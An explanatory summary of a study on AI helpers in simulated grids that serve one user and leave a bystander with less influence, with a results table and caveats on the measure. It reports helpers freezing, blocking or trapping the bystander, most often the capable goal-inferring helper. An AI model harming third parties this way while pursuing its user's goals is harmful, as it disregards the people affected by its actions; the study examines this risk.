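Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. For example, a robot that clears a hallway for its owner may stack the boxes outside her flatmate's door. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 400 randomly generated grids, each with a user, a bystander and a helper that served only the user. The study counted a bystander as disempowered if her actions influenced what happened less than they would have with a helper that moved at random.

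| What the helper can do | Bystander disempowered, helper increases user's empowerment (per cent of grids) | Bystander disempowered, helper infers user's goal (per cent of grids) |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

Inferring the user's goal was no safer for bystanders, and with the most capable helper it was much worse. That helper froze the bystander whenever she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to achieve. In other grids, a helper trained to increase empowerment stayed on the bystander's destination, or left her trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

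The figures near 50 per cent are weaker evidence than they seem. The definition counts any loss of influence, however small, so a helper with no real effect on bystanders could score about half by chance. The figures also compare the helper with one that moves boxes at random, which may itself free some people and block others. The 96 per cent figure is much too high to explain this way.

An obvious remedy is to have the helper increase both people's empowerment. In 106 grids where the bystander had been left worse off, this raised her empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer of her own goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and note that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. The helper would also have to know what each bystander is able to do, which gets harder as more people are present.
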